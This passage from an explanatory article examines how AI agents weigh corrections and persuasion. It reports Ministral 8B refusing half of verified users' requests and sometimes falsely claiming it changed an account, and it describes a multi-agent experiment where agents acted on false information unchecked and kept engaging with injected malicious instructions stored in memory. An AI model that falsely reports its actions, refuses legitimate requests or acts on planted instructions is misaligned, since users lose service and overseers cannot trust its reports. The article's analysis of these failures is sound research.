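| **Ordinary instructions** | 97% | 99% |
| **Told to require evidence** | 11% | 38% |

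Over 100 conversations with incorrect challenges and 100 with correct ones, the instruction would prevent 86 false acceptances and cause 61 false rejections. If both mistakes are equally bad, the instruction helps only when fewer than about 59% of challenges are correct. Most challenges from honest, competent teammates may well be correct, in which case the instruction could make the group perform worse.

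False rejections also appeared in the customer-support study, where Ministral 8B refused 50.4% of the requests from verified users. In another 20.0%, it falsely told the user that it had changed the account, which in a group would give the other agents another false message to assess. User pressure may not have been the cause, because the model also failed the checks without it.

The comparison between the two kinds of mistake is imperfect because the questions a model got right may have been easier or harder than those it got wrong. The user also named real textbooks only when the user was right, so a model could have judged some citations by recognising the title.

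### Training for both mistakes

Since instructions mostly change how readily a model gives in, developers can try to train models to tell good persuasion from bad. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) had models hold branching conversations in which one tried to persuade another, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards a wrong one. They then trained models to prefer replies that accepted good persuasion and resisted bad persuasion. Training models only to resist bad persuasion made them worse at accepting good persuasion, and vice versa.

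They also tested the trained models in debates between a stronger and a weaker model. Before training, the pair could perform like either the stronger or the weaker model, depending on which answered first. After training, order mattered less and the stronger model improved the weaker one's results more consistently. This is encouraging for groups of agents, because a receiver usually can't control which message arrives first.

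Basta and colleagues object that work on balanced persuasion reports resistance and acceptance separately, even though a model that changes its answers less often will accept fewer corrections, both good and bad. The objection matters less if training makes a model accept more good corrections and fewer bad ones. A change in its overall readiness to accept corrections would move both rates in the same direction, so the model must have become better at telling good corrections from bad.

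### Acting before checking

Agents that can check a message don't always do so before they act. Techno-Science describes a 2026 experiment that ran eight small virtual worlds, each with ten agents, for 16 days. The agents could use tools, write to each other and store memories. The researchers then hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the worlds resisted all three attacks.

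In every world affected by the false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it. Other agents could then receive it as if it were an established fact. A later check might correct the first agent's belief, but it wouldn't undo the action or reach everyone who had read the message.

The experiment appears to be Emergence World 2, from the start-up Emergence. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) also describes a 16-day trial in which agents accepted false information without verifying it, but gives the number of worlds as seven. The company's earlier platform, described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), gave agents more than 120 tools and live information such as news and weather. Agents with these resources can check many claims, so a lack of tools probably doesn't explain all of their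 failures to check.

The researchers designed the experiment to expose weaknesses, and the published accounts omit the share of agents that failed to check. The experiment is therefore evidence that this failure can happen with several models over a long period, but not of how often it would happen in ordinary work. The accounts also omit the number of true messages that the agents wrongly ignored.

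The malicious instructions led to a different failure, in which some agents recognised them as dangerous and warned their neighbours but kept interacting with them. This resembles the gap between judgement and action in *Under the Influence*. In the database group, software could close that gap by blocking the conversion until the coder has recorded the result of a trial.

Some of the instructions also ended up in the agents' memories. In one case, agents returned to a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack, so a test that ended on the first day would have missed it. An agent that discards a message therefore also has to remove it from memory, or at least mark it there as false. Otherwise the coder could reject the researcher's report on Monday, find "convert the date columns" in the group's shared notes on Wednesday, and convert them.
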